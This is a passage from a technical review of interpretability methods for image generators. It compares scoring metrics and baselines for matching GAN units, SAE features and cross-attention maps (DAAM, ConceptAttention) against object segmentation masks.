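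In both cases the score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale all scores to between 0 and 1, then measure the share of neurons whose score falls by more than 0.001. They do this for real neurons in eight settings, covering image and language models, and for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly and are active with various frequencies. A scoring method passes if the share is above 90% for both real and simulated neurons in each test.

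The next table gives their results for ten of the scores. In each cell, the first number is for real neurons and the second for simulated ones.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% / 100% | 99.8% / 100% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% / 100% | 99.8% / 100% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% / 100% | 99.3% / 100% | yes |
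| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | 95.6% / 100% | 99.5% / 100% | yes |
| Recall: share of active examples that have the label | 98.7% / 100% | 0% / 0% | no |
| Precision: share of labelled examples that are active | 45.7% / 0% | 99.8% / 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% / 60% | 70.4% / 69.7% | no |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | 95.0% / 100% | 59.2% / 60% | no |
| Difference in mean activation with and without the label | 59.8% / 60% | 99.3% / 100% | no |

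Recall and precision have these meanings because Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activation as the truth and the label as the prediction. Some other authors do the reverse, which swaps recall and precision.

If the match is perfect, halving or doubling the labels lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5, because only half of the union is still shared. Recall stays at 1 when labels are added, because all active examples still have the label. A common check is to look at a feature's most active images and confirm that the named object is there. This measures only recall, so it can't distinguish "dog" from "animal".

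Accuracy and AUC fail because most concepts are rare. If an object covers 0.1% of all pixels, halving its mask lowers the accuracy of a perfect feature by only 0.0005, since the feature and the mask still agree on almost every pixel. For simulated neurons that are active on more than 10% of examples, every score except recall passed the extra-labels test, but many SAE features are active far less often.

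The same weakness can affect studies that use accuracy to select features. Baker looks for the smallest set of SAE features that lets a simple classifier reach 95% of the accuracy it has with all features. For an object that covers 4% of the cells, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 96% of the time and would meet that target without using any feature. The problem is smaller for objects that fill much of the picture, as they probably do in Baker's images, since each prompt asks for a single subject.

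The choice of examples can also make a good score fail. Correlation passed the extra-labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly, but failed when half of the sample came from the 0.2% of inputs with the highest activations. The score of Ferrando and colleagues averages over only the most activating images, so it probably has a similar bias. If a feature activates only on brown dogs but is labeled "dog", its top five images all contain brown dogs, and the sample omits the white dogs that would lower the score.

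We can also apply the tests, as a thought experiment, to a whole naming rule. Suppose someone deletes the sofa masks from half of the images. The pooled IoU of a sofa feature falls to about half its original value. But if one matching image is enough to assign a name, the feature still gets "sofa" from the other half, and its dictionary entry doesn't change. So IoU passing the tests is weak evidence that a rule would pass them if it computes IoU image by image and keeps every success.

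Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Random extra labels are unlike real mistakes, which tend to involve related things, though the researchers got almost identical results when they used real broader categories. Both tests start from a neuron with a correct name, so they do not cover a feature that should have no name, such as the always-on feature that has a high IoU for backgrounds.

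### Alternatives to IoU

F1 is the score closest to IoU. It divides twice the shared pixels by the sum of the two areas, and it follows directly from the IoU:

F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU)

IoU and F1 always rank a pair of matches in the same order, so both select the same best name for a feature. Cutoffs must be converted between them, because an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67. Averaging over features can make the two scores rank methods differently. If one method has two features with an IoU of 0.5 each, and another has features with 0.1 and 0.95, the second method has the higher mean IoU (0.525 against 0.5) but the lower mean F1 (0.58 against 0.67).

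Correlation doesn't need a threshold, because it compares the activation strengths directly with the labels after subtracting the mean of each. Oikarinen and colleagues compared the scores on neurons whose correct name is known, such as those in the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. They scored every neuron with every name and measured, on a scale up to 1, how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones. Correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. They think the scores without a threshold do better because a yes-or-no map discards information and because one threshold rarely suits all neurons.

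Correlation also suits generators because it prevents always-on features from being labelled. Their maps are the same everywhere, so they have no variation to correlate with a mask. Correlation accepts fractions too, so a 40 × 40 object can enter an 8 × 8 grid as a cell with the value 0.39 instead of disappearing. Cosine similarity is a poor substitute because it doesn't subtract the means. Its value for an always-on map is the square root of the object's share of the picture, or 0.77 for a background that fills 60% of it. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

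Correlation also penalizes uneven activation. A feature that is strongly active on a dog's head and weakly active on its body scores lower than one that is equally active on both, even if the two cover the same pixels. IoU is a closer measure of which pixels a feature covers.

### What to compare a score with

Even an unrelated map overlaps a mask to some extent. If a region covers a share p of the pixels, the mask covers a share q, and they have nothing to do with each other, the expected result is roughly

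IoU = pq / (p + q − pq)

If a feature and a mask each cover 10% of the pixels, independently of each other, their expected IoU is about 0.01/0.19 = 0.053 and their expected accuracy is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Such a pair would pass both conditions of *GAN Dissection*. Accidental matches are also more likely because each of the 512 units in a layer gets the best match from a list of more than 1,700 names, including those for object halves. Still, such matches seem to have been rare. In the first layer of their living-room GAN, Bau and colleagues found no units that matched objects well, apart from two that were biased towards the ceiling.

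Three baselines show how much of a score needs no knowledge of the particular picture:

- An always-on map gives the object's share of the pixels. It costs nothing to compute, and a feature that doesn't beat it has shown nothing about location.
- Shuffled masks pair the activation map from one image with the mask from another. This preserves the size and usual position of both but breaks the link to the individual picture. Tinaz and colleagues found features that are active only in a certain corner or along an edge, whatever the image shows. A feature along the top edge would overlap many skies, and its score would be about as high with shuffled masks.
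- Random features replace the learned direction with a random one. They show whether the SAE's training, or the choice of single units, contributes anything. The random maps should be active on as many positions as the real ones, since the size of the region alone affects the IoU.

Each baseline has to go through the whole procedure, including the choice of the best name. Otherwise, only the real features benefit from a search through many names. The final scores should also come from images that were not used to choose the names, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend.

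Ferrando and colleagues show how high a baseline can be. They describe an SAE feature by adding its direction to the image encoder's activations for a blank white picture and asking the language model to describe the picture. SAM 2 then segments the described thing in real photographs, and they compare the resulting masks with the positions where the feature is active. The mean IoU over 1,000 features was 0.204. Descriptions obtained from random directions of the same length had a mean IoU of 0.149, and descriptions of other, randomly chosen features had a mean of 0.138, so descriptions unrelated to the feature being tested scored about 70% as high as its own.

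One likely reason is that the photographs come from ImageNet, where a single object often fills much of the picture, so many descriptions lead to similar masks. The IoU also barely separated the methods that Ferrando and colleagues compared, which scored 0.204, 0.206 and 0.209. Another of their measures distinguished right descriptions from wrong ones much more clearly. They generated images from each description and calculated how often these images activated the feature more than a random photograph did. The result was 0.69 for the real features and about 0.44 for both controls, where 0.5 is chance.

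## Naming features by the objects they overlap

*GAN Dissection* takes units in GANs and names them after the objects whose masks they overlap. Tinaz and colleagues do the same for SAE directions in Stable Diffusion. They also run the procedure in reverse, using the names to predict where objects will appear in an unfinished image.

### Object units in GANs

Bau and colleagues examined Progressive GANs, which learn to make small images first and larger ones later. Each network had learned from photographs of one kind of place, such as living rooms, kitchens or churches. The photographs came from LSUN, a large collection of scene images.

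One unit in the third layer of a dining-room GAN matches dining tables with an IoU of 0.34, and another in the fourth layer of a living-room GAN matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. Both scores come from 1,000 generated images. If the unit's active region and the tables have the same total area, an IoU of 0.34 means that about half of the region lies on tables. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so no single colour or texture could explain the match. Bau and colleagues interpret such units as a sign that GANs generate objects using abstractions similar to those of people.

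Many units match the same objects. In the dining-room layer, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables, and in the living-room layer, 65 of 512 match sofas. The units' names also fit the rooms that the GANs generate. The kitchen GAN has units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and the conference-room GAN has separate units for a person's head and body.

The matches depend strongly on the layer. The living-room GAN has 14 internal convolutional layers, and almost no unit in the first one matches an object. Many units in layers 4 to 7 match objects or their parts, and layers 4 to 6 match the widest range of objects. From layer 10 on, most matches are with materials, edges and colours.

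Part of the increase in object matches over the first few layers may come from grid resolution, since early layers have coarser grids and a coarse map fits most masks badly. The later decline is harder to explain this way, because the grids keep getting finer towards the output, which should make objects easier to match. A raw count also depends on how many units a layer has, so the share of matching units is a better basis for comparing layers.

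Bau and colleagues also compared layer 4 in three versions of the Progressive GAN, starting with a baseline. In the second version, the discriminator also received a statistic about how much the images in a batch differ from each other, which raised the number of object, part and material types with a matching unit by more than 40%. The third version also normalised the activations at each position, and the number of units that match any class rose by another 19%. As these counts rose, the images also became more realistic, as measured by a standard distance between the statistics of generated and real images.

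Similarly, as a bedroom GAN trained, more of its units matched objects, the matches covered more classes, and the average IoU rose.

### Reading the counts

The number of matching units and the number of matched types can change independently. A layer with 65 sofa units and no other matches would have more matching units but fewer matched types than a layer with one unit for each of ten kinds of furniture.

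The 65 sofa units also may not be 65 separate representations of sofas. Some may follow armrests or cushions, some may respond to sofas on one side of the room, and some may be near copies of each other. The IoU cutoff of 0.05 is low as well. If a unit's region and the object have equal areas, the unit reaches the cutoff when only about a tenth of its region lies on sofas. The 65 units therefore probably include many that are much less specific than the one with an IoU of 0.29.

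Comparing GANs is also difficult because each GAN's reference masks come from the images it generates. An object that a GAN never draws has no mask, so no unit can match it. The batch statistic encourages varied images, which probably contain more kinds of objects. The increase of more than 40% could therefore partly reflect a change in what the GAN draws rather than in how it organises its units. Dividing the number of matched object types by the number that appear in the images would help separate the two.

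The segmenter may also find more objects in more realistic images, which would raise the counts for better GANs even if their units were equally specific. The same bias could affect the trend during training, because a Progressive GAN makes low-resolution images in its early stages. Bau and colleagues say that their method isn't designed to compare the quality of GANs. They compared one network per version, so the results don't show how much the counts would vary between training runs of the same version.

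The comparison between layers avoids most of these problems because every layer of a GAN contributes to the same images and is compared with the same masks, so the peak in the middle layers is the most reliable of these results. But a layer with no unit that matches "lamp" may still represent lamps through a combination of units.

### A concept dictionary for Stable Diffusion

Tinaz and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from 200,000 prompts taken from LAION-COCO, a collection of web images with machine-written captions. They recorded the change that each of three U-Net blocks made to the activations. The down block lies where the network is shrinking the grid, the middle block where the grid is smallest, and the up block where the network is enlarging it.

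Tinaz and colleagues did this at t = 1, 0.5 and 0 of the 50-step process. At each step, Stable Diffusion runs once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and uses the difference to follow the prompt more closely. The researchers recorded both runs and trained a separate SAE for every combination of block, step and type of run, for a total of 18 at each level of sparsity.

Each SAE has its own 5,120 features, so feature 100 at t = 1 has no particular connection to feature 100 at t = 0.5, and the features need new names at every step.

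None of the SAEs captures everything in the activations. The table shows the share of the variation in the activations that each SAE reproduces (the explained variance) for the runs with the prompt and 20 active features at each position.

| Block | Grid | t = 1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 16 × 16 | 60.5% | 45.1% | 44.8% |
| Middle | 8 × 8 | 63.3% | 57.0% | 57.3% |
| Up | 16 × 16 | 65.3% | 52.9% | 52.5% |

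The features can therefore miss half or more of the variation. If they fail to locate an object, the information may still be in the part of the activations that the SAE left out.

Tinaz and colleagues built the concept dictionary by running their labelling chain (a tagger, a detector and SAM) on images generated from 40,000 new prompts. Some entries contain a single word, such as "tree", and others list several names.

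The names within each entry become more similar as generation proceeds. Tinaz and colleagues measured this with Word2Vec, which assigns similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. The average similarity between the names in an entry and the entry's mean vector rises from 0.588 at t = 1 to 0.639 at t = 0.5 and 0.664 at t = 0. Over the same steps, the average similarity between the entries of different features falls from 0.433 to 0.363 and then 0.344. They conclude that the features become purer and more distinct.

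The differences between steps are small compared with those between features. At each step, the first measure has a standard deviation of about 0.17 to 0.18, so many features at t = 1 have more uniform entries than a typical feature at t = 0. The measure also depends on how many names a feature's entry contains, since an entry with only one name is perfectly uniform. A feature that rarely matches anything could therefore appear highly uniform.

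### From names back to masks

Tinaz and colleagues use the dictionary to predict where an object will be in a new image, given only the features at one step:

1. At each position of the grid, take the most active features.
2. Look up their object names in the dictionary and combine the names' Word2Vec vectors into one vector u for the position.
3. Convert a noun from the prompt into its own vector v, and compute its similarity to every position.
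4. Mark the positions where the similarity is above a preset threshold.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is a predicted mask for the noun, which they compare with the mask that the labelling chain draws on the finished image.

In an invented two-dimensional example, "dog" is (1, 0), "cat" is (0.8, 0.6) and "sofa" is (0, 1). A feature named both "dog" and "cat" gets the mean of their vectors, (0.9, 0.3). Its cosine is 0.95 with both "dog" and "cat", and 0.32 with "sofa". With a threshold of 0.7, a position where only this feature is active belongs to the masks of both "dog" and "cat". If a sofa feature is also active there, the average of the two features' vectors is (0.45, 0.65). The cosine with "dog" falls to 0.57, so the position drops out of the dog mask even though the first feature is still active.

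The word vectors let the method find objects whose exact names aren't in the dictionary, for example by matching "puppy" in a prompt to features named only "dog". But Word2Vec also gives similar vectors to words for different things that often occur together. The predicted mask for "plate" may therefore include the food on it, even if the generator has separate features for plates and food.

An error in the final mask can come from the features, their dictionary entries, the word vectors, the threshold or the reference mask. This makes the test demanding for the features, because errors from the other sources can obscure the information they contain.

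### Predicting the layout at the first step

Tinaz and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 prompts that they had not used to train the SAEs or build the dictionary. They left out nouns that the labelling chain hadn't detected and nouns that have no Word2Vec vector.

Features from the middle block at t = 1 gave a mean IoU of about 0.26. At this step, the input is pure noise, and the model's estimate of the finished picture contains no recognisable objects. Earlier researchers had noticed that the rough structure of an image forms in the first few steps. The result of Tinaz and colleagues suggests that some of this structure is present before the network has finished its first pass.

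The predictions were better at t = 0.5 than at t = 1 and hardly improved after that. Tinaz and colleagues infer that the layout is mostly final by the middle of the process. Since they tested only three steps, the improvement could have happened anywhere between t = 1 and t = 0.5. They also attribute part of the plateau to the reference masks, which are often less accurate than the late predictions. Features could therefore keep improving after t = 0.5 without scoring higher.

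Their church example shows another way progress can go unnoticed. The predicted mask covers the building at t = 0.5 but leaves out the doors and windows at t = 0, probably because those regions now have features with more specific names. If the reference mask for "church" includes the doors and windows, the more detailed representation gets a lower IoU.

All three blocks allow some prediction of the layout. The up block gives the most accurate masks and the middle block the least accurate, which Tinaz and colleagues attribute to the middle block's coarser grid. This is plausible, because the middle block has 8 × 8 positions and the other two have 16 × 16. Reducing the up block's predictions to 8 × 8 before scoring them would show how much of the gap remains. Grid size can't explain why the down block does worse than the up block, since their grids are the same size.

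Features from the run with the prompt give better masks than features from the run with the empty prompt. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that the prompt adds information about what the objects are, while the empty-prompt features may encode simpler visual properties. The SAEs reconstruct the empty-prompt activations better at t = 1 and about equally well later, so reconstruction quality doesn't explain the difference.

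### What an IoU of 0.26 means

Whether 0.26 is high depends on how well one could locate the objects without using any features. Skies are usually at the top of a picture, grass is usually at the bottom, and the main subject is often near the middle. An average mask for each noun would capture this. The mask for "dog" would include every position that belongs to a dog in more than a chosen fraction of the dog masks from other images. That mask would be the prediction for every new image with a dog.

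A fixed mask can score quite well. Suppose it is always a square in the middle of the picture, half as wide and half as high as the picture. An object of the same shape and size has an IoU of 0.39 with this square if it lies an eighth of the picture's width further left and an eighth of its height further up, and an IoU of 0.14 if it lies in a corner. A score of 0.26 is between the two, so a fixed mask might reach it for many subjects.

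Tinaz and colleagues describe no baseline of this kind. Their random baseline of 0.25 comes from their test of moving objects, where it is the chance that an object lands in the intended quarter of the picture. It is unrelated to the IoU of 0.26.

The method may even include an average mask unintentionally. An SAE feature that activates along the top edge, whatever the image shows, could overlap a sky well enough to be named "sky". It would then help predict a band of sky at the top of every picture whose prompt mentions one. The prediction would often be right, but it would contain no information about the particular picture.

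A stricter comparison would use two images generated from the same prompt with different starting noise. If the features contain the layout of one particular image, the predicted mask should fit that image better than the other. If it fits both equally well, the features encode only where such an object usually appears for that prompt.

The improvement between t = 1 and t = 0.5 is more informative than either score alone. The simplest explanation for it is that the later features contain more about the layout of the particular image. An average mask is the same at every step, so it can't explain the increase. The quality of the SAEs can't explain it either, since they reproduce less of the activations at t = 0.5 than at t = 1. The more uniform dictionary entries may explain some of it. The score at the first step doesn't show how much of the layout is specific to the image, but Tinaz and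 colleagues' interventions at that step provide separate evidence.

A mean of 0.26 could also understate how good the features are. On an 8 × 8 grid, even a perfect feature scores poorly on small objects, and the mean includes every noun that the labelling chain found. The features might locate skies and walls well but miss nearly all the cups. Separate scores for large and small objects, each next to its own average-mask baseline, would show whether the features do well on large objects or are mediocre on everything.

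### Names from a vision-language model

Researchers can also name a feature without masks by showing the images that activate it most strongly to a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) and asking what the images have in common. Surkov and colleagues did this for SDXL Turbo with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

GPT-4o named each feature from three groups of images, all generated from a pool of 50,000 random LAION-COCO prompts: images on which the feature is inactive, a series with increasing activation, and the five images with the highest activation. The active images appeared next to copies in which the regions where the feature is weak were faded out. GPT-4o could write up to 400 words of reasoning before answering with a phrase of at most 15 words. One description in the paper gives a total of 14 images per feature, not counting the faded copies, and another adds up to 19.

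Surkov and colleagues published the names of the first ten and last ten features of one block. About two thirds of these 20 names refer to kinds of things a segmenter could outline, such as eyewear, sneakers or indoor plants. The others include "Modern minimalist interior design", "Technical diagrams and instructional content" and "Handling or manipulating various objects". A concept dictionary made from object masks can contain names like these only as lists of the objects involved, if at all.

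Tinaz and colleagues ran into this limit when they wanted features for artistic styles. They found features for a cartoon look and for paintings by using the dictionary and inspecting the most active images by hand. They also noticed that several features are often active on the same region, and suggest that one may stand for "food" and another for "round". Overlap with object masks would name both "food".

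Surkov and colleagues found the names from GPT-4o satisfactory for only one of the four blocks they studied. That block strongly influences the overall composition of the image, while the other three have subtler effects.

The names were checked in two ways. The first used CLIP, a model that gives matching images and texts similar vectors. The average similarity between a feature's name and the images where the feature was highly active was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images generated from the name. The second check used images generated from the 100 prompts most similar to each name. On average, the feature was active in 60% of these images, compared with 6% for random prompts. Its activity covered more than 30% of the picture in only 27% of the images.

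Both checks show that the names are far better than chance, but neither tests whether a feature is active on the object it is named after. A feature named "upper body clothing" could be active on faces and still pass, because most pictures of shirts also contain a face. Comparing the feature's activations with a mask of the clothing would reveal the error. Someone could combine the two approaches by giving the name to an open-vocabulary segmenter and scoring the overlap between its mask and the feature's activations, much as Ferrando and colleagues did for image encoders.

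Tinaz and colleagues chose masks because they distrust names from language models. They argue that the models can invent objects, handle spatial relations and counting badly, and change their answers with the wording of the instructions. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) offer some support for the last point in *Revelio*. They asked GPT-4o to choose one of four ratings for how specific the common theme of a feature's top ten images was, and found its answers noisy and very sensitive to the instructions.

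Kim and colleagues therefore relied mainly on photographs with known classes, such as breeds of cats and dogs, and measured how much the class varied among a feature's top images. They couldn't use masks because they averaged the activations over each image before training their SAEs, which leaves a single number per image and no activation map. Their findings and those of Surkov and colleagues both concern GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and may not hold for newer ones.

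The two approaches also differ in how many model runs they need as the number of features grows. Neither study reports what the naming cost, but the number of runs gives a rough idea. With masks, Tinaz and colleagues processed each of their 40,000 images once and could use the result for every feature in every SAE. A vision-language model needs a separate request for each feature. Naming the 5,120 features of one SAE, with 14 images and nine faded copies per feature, would mean sending almost 118,000 images. The nine SAEs that Tinaz and colleagues trained on runs with the prompt would need 46,080 requests.

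Any of the 40,000 images in which a feature is active can add a name to its dictionary entry, whereas GPT-4o names the feature from fewer than 20 images. Using a small sample of the strongest examples tends to make a name too narrow, while the dictionary includes accidental matches.

### Diffusion transformers

Both approaches start from a feature, but researchers often want to know which features belong to a given object. With a concept dictionary, they can search the entries. To move dogs in images, Tinaz and colleagues collected every feature whose entry contained the word "dog". Baker describes finding a concept's features as nontrivial and reviews methods for doing so. One of them, SAeUron, selects features that are more active on images of the concept than on other images.

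*D-Scope* takes a different route for diffusion transformers. For each SAE feature, it collects the 64 image patches on which the feature is most active, with no more than one patch per image. A model similar to CLIP, called SigLIP 2, turns each patch P_j into a vector E(P_j). The feature's position in this space is the average of these vectors, weighted by the activation a_j in each patch and scaled to length 1:

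v = (Σ a_j E(P_j)) / |Σ a_j E(P_j)|

A user types a phrase, and the method returns the feature whose vector is closest to the phrase's vector. It can also subtract a reference phrase before searching. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" moves the search away from features for dresses in general and towards features for the colour red.

No feature needs a written name, and the vocabulary is as large as that of SigLIP 2. But the search always returns the closest feature, even if the SAE has none for the thing searched for, so the user has to check the patches to see whether the match is real. The patches also come from around the point of highest activation and don't show how far the activation extends. A feature for dogs' noses and a feature for whole dogs could both be close to "dog", and measuring their overlap with a mask would distinguish them. *D-Scope* uses masks from SAM 3 only to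 mark the region of the picture to change.

The study also shows that the number of nameable features depends on how the SAE was trained. Across 150 SAEs, accurate reconstruction didn't guarantee many usable features. One extreme SAE reproduced 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features, and only 0.5% of the features in a sample were active in the 64 different images the method requires. A small concept dictionary may therefore result from a poorly trained SAE and reveal little about the generator.

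Of the earlier studies that *D-Scope* reviews, only the one by Tinaz and colleagues uses segmentation to help name a diffusion model's features, and its generator is a U-Net. Diffusion transformers may still lack a concept dictionary based on masks. Tinaz and colleagues expect similar concepts to appear in diffusion transformers because they think the concepts depend more on the training objective than on the architecture, but they did not test this.

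The comparison with masks should be easier in the newer models because their grids are finer. The two transformers in *D-Scope* have 1,024 and 4,096 positions per image, or grids of 32 × 32 and 64 × 64. Surkov and colleagues also used a 64 × 64 grid when they trained an SAE on a version of FLUX. In a 512 × 512 pixel image, each cell of a 64 × 64 grid would cover 8 × 8 pixels, compared with 64 × 64 pixels in the middle block of Stable Diffusion v1.4. Many objects smaller than one cell in the older model would cover dozens of cells in the finer grid.

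## Testing attention maps and probes for a named object

Researchers name units and SAE directions by finding which masks they overlap. With attention maps and probes, the researcher first chooses a name, such as "dog", and then checks whether the map for it covers the dog. Accidental matches are less of a problem here because the researcher doesn't search through hundreds of names. But the map may still cover the dog for reasons that have little to do with the word.

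### How DAAM builds a map for a word

In a cross-attention layer, every grid position i has a vector qᵢ, and every token j of the prompt has a vector kⱼ. The layer multiplies them to compute the weight of token j at position i:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, and the weights at each position add up to 1. Each token also has a second vector vⱼ, and position i receives the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The weights of "dog" at all positions form an attention map. A layer does this several times in parallel, in copies called heads that have different learned parameters. A word therefore has a separate map for every head, layer and step.

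Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combine these maps into one. Their method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), has four steps:

1. Generate the image and record the word's map in every head, layer and step.
2. Enlarge all the maps to the size of the image by smooth interpolation.
3. Add them up, pixel by pixel, to get a total D.
4. Mark every pixel where D is at least a fraction τ of its highest value in the image.

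Attention was chosen partly because the alternatives were impractical. Using gradients to compute how each pixel depends on each word would take a separate backward pass for every pixel, across all the generation steps. Changing the input to see its effect on the picture was also impractical, because even small changes gave very different pictures in pilot tests.

*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the attention maps from each step separate so that users can follow a word's map through generation, because adding them up hides when the map takes shape.

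### DAAM's scores on generated images

Tang and colleagues generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from COCO captions, and another 100 from captions in which they had randomly swapped the nouns. Two annotators then drew the reference masks by hand in Photoshop, outlining every object in the picture that the prompt named with a countable noun. Drawing the masks by hand avoids a detector's mistakes, but it limits the test to 200 images.

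The table shows the mean IoU in percent for DAAM (τ = 0.4) and some of the segmenters it was compared with in 2022.

| Method | COCO captions, 80 COCO classes | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former, trained on COCO's masks | 84.0 | 32.5 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg, trained on masks with free text | 78.6 | 71.6 | 70.9 |
| STEGO, trained without masks | 35.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
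| DAAM | 64.8 | 60.7 | 58.3 |
| Whole image as the mask | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.3 |

DAAM scores about three times as high as a mask of the whole image. It beats Mask2Former on all nouns because Mask2Former can label only 80 classes. CLIPSeg, which is also given the nouns, is more accurate than DAAM even though it uses only the finished image. Of the three thresholds tested (0.3, 0.4 and 0.5), 0.4 was best in three of four comparisons, and the others usually scored a few points lower.

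Masks can only test words for things with an outline. It is unclear which pixels belong to "running", for example, so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the maps for other parts of speech. Raters judged more than 90% of the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives to be at least "fair".

The hand-drawn masks leave out objects that the generator failed to draw. DAAM always marks some region, because its threshold is a fraction of the word's own maximum, so its map for a missing giraffe is entirely wrong but doesn't lower the score. Missing objects are common with prompts like "a giraffe and a zebra". Both objects appeared in only 52% of the images when they were from the same category and 61% when they were from different ones. The mean IoU between the two words' maps was 46.7% for same-category pairs and 22.9% for the others. When the maps overlapped strongly, the image usually lacked one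 of the objects.

The maps of different words overlap considerably even when no object is missing from the image. In images generated from 1,000 COCO captions, the maps of unrelated words in the same prompt had a mean IoU of 47.5%. This average probably includes words such as "the", whose maps spread widely, but it still suggests that part of DAAM's score reflects where the main subject is, regardless of the word. A simple control would be to score the map of another word in the prompt against the dog's mask.

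### ConceptAttention

In a U-Net, the prompt's vectors stay the same from layer to layer. Multi-modal diffusion transformers such as Flux and SD3 instead put image tokens and prompt tokens into one sequence and update both in every layer. A map for a word that isn't in the prompt would require adding the word, which would change the picture. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solve this by adding words that the image cannot draw on:

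1. Choose some words, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", and turn each into a vector with the model's text encoder.
2. In every layer, process these concept vectors with the weights that the model has already learned for prompt tokens.
3. Let the concept vectors draw on the image tokens and on each other, but let the image and prompt tokens ignore them. The picture then stays exactly the same.
4. Take the layer's attention output at each image position, oᵢ, and for each concept, o_c, and compare them.
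5. Average the resulting maps over layers. Helbling and colleagues use the last 10 of Flux's 18 multi-modal layers.

The comparison in step 4 gives each concept a share of every position:

share of concept c at position i = exp(oᵢ · o_c) / Σ_b exp(oᵢ · o_b)

The sum runs over all the chosen concepts, so the map for "dog" depends on which other concepts are chosen. If "dog" were the only one, its share would be 1 everywhere.

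DAAM uses the attention weights, whereas ConceptAttention uses the vectors that attention produces. This change raised the mean IoU on one benchmark from 59.9% to 71.0% in the same generator. Without the exchange with the image in step 3, the concept vectors could draw only on each other, and the score fell to 34.9%.

### Passing a photograph through a generator

Helbling and colleagues tested their maps on photographs that people had already segmented. A generator normally starts from noise, so they had to bring each photograph into a form it could process. The model's autoencoder first compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers x₀, called the latent. They then mix it with random noise ε, as in training:

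x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

The network processes x_t as if it were halfway through generating the picture, and its activations are recorded. Of the noise levels tested, the middle of the range (timestep 500 of 1,000) gave the best maps. Almost clean images gave worse maps, perhaps because the network does little at that stage except refine details.

This makes the detector unnecessary and comparisons easier, because networks that don't generate images can process the same photographs. The table gives the mean IoU in percent on ImageNet-Segmentation (4,276 photographs, mostly of one central object) and PascalVOC (930 photographs for the single-class test and 1,449 for the test with several classes). DINO is an image encoder trained on images without text.

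| Method | Network | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Attention weights | Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| TransInterp | CLIP | 62.0 | 57.1 | not tested |
| Attention weights | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | not tested |

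DINO's map doesn't depend on a word, yet it comes within two points of ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation. When each photograph has one main object, a method can do well by finding that object and ignoring the name. For the tests with one class, Helbling and colleagues also supplied the correct class and a few background words. The test with several classes better checks whether a method uses the names, because the method has to assign each position to the right class. ConceptAttention's lead is much larger on that test.

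Using photographs also changes what the test measures. At medium noise levels, the dog is still partly visible in the input and the network can recognise it, whereas at the start of generation the input contains no dog. Because denoising requires recognition, the network presumably uses the same ability halfway through generating its own picture, but Tinaz and colleagues found that the layout is mostly settled by then. A good map of a photograph is therefore weak evidence of how the generator determines where to put a dog.

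The generator may also process photographs differently from its own pictures. In *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran DAAM on COCO photographs with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and got a mean IoU of about 35%, while Tang and colleagues got about 60% on generated images. Some of this gap comes from smaller objects in the photographs, where a mask of the whole image scored 14.9%, compared with about 20% on the generated images. The two studies also used different generators and chose nouns differently. A direct test would add noise to a generated image, pass it through the network again, and score both the new map and the one recorded during generation against the same hand-drawn mask.

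### Why better generators can have worse maps

Meng, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power* that better generators often don't have better attention maps, as they should if the maps show how well a generator connects words to regions. Segmentation methods developed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 did poorly on SDXL, PixArt-Sigma and Flux, and sometimes segmented worse than on the older models.

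They trace part of the problem to tokens with no visual meaning, such as the marker at the start of the prompt. This marker gets most of the weight at nearly every position, and small changes in its share distort all the other weights, as the invented numbers below show.

| Position | Start marker | "cat" | "grass" | "grass" as a share of "cat" and "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
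| Lawn | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The raw weight of "grass" is higher on the cat's face than on the lawn. Meng and colleagues correct this by dividing each word's weight at each position by the total weight of the content words there. They then rescale each word's map to run from 0 to 1, because words for foreground objects tend to get higher weights everywhere. This imbalance may also explain some of DAAM's low score on photographs with several classes, where each position is assigned to its highest-scoring word.

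They also replace DAAM's plain sum over heads with a weighted sum. Each head contributes a vector to the layer's output, and they weight its map by the product of that vector with the whole output, so that heads with little influence count less. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) addresses the same weakness by using the heads that respond most to the concept. A low score can therefore result from combining the maps badly, even if the generator connects the word to the right region.

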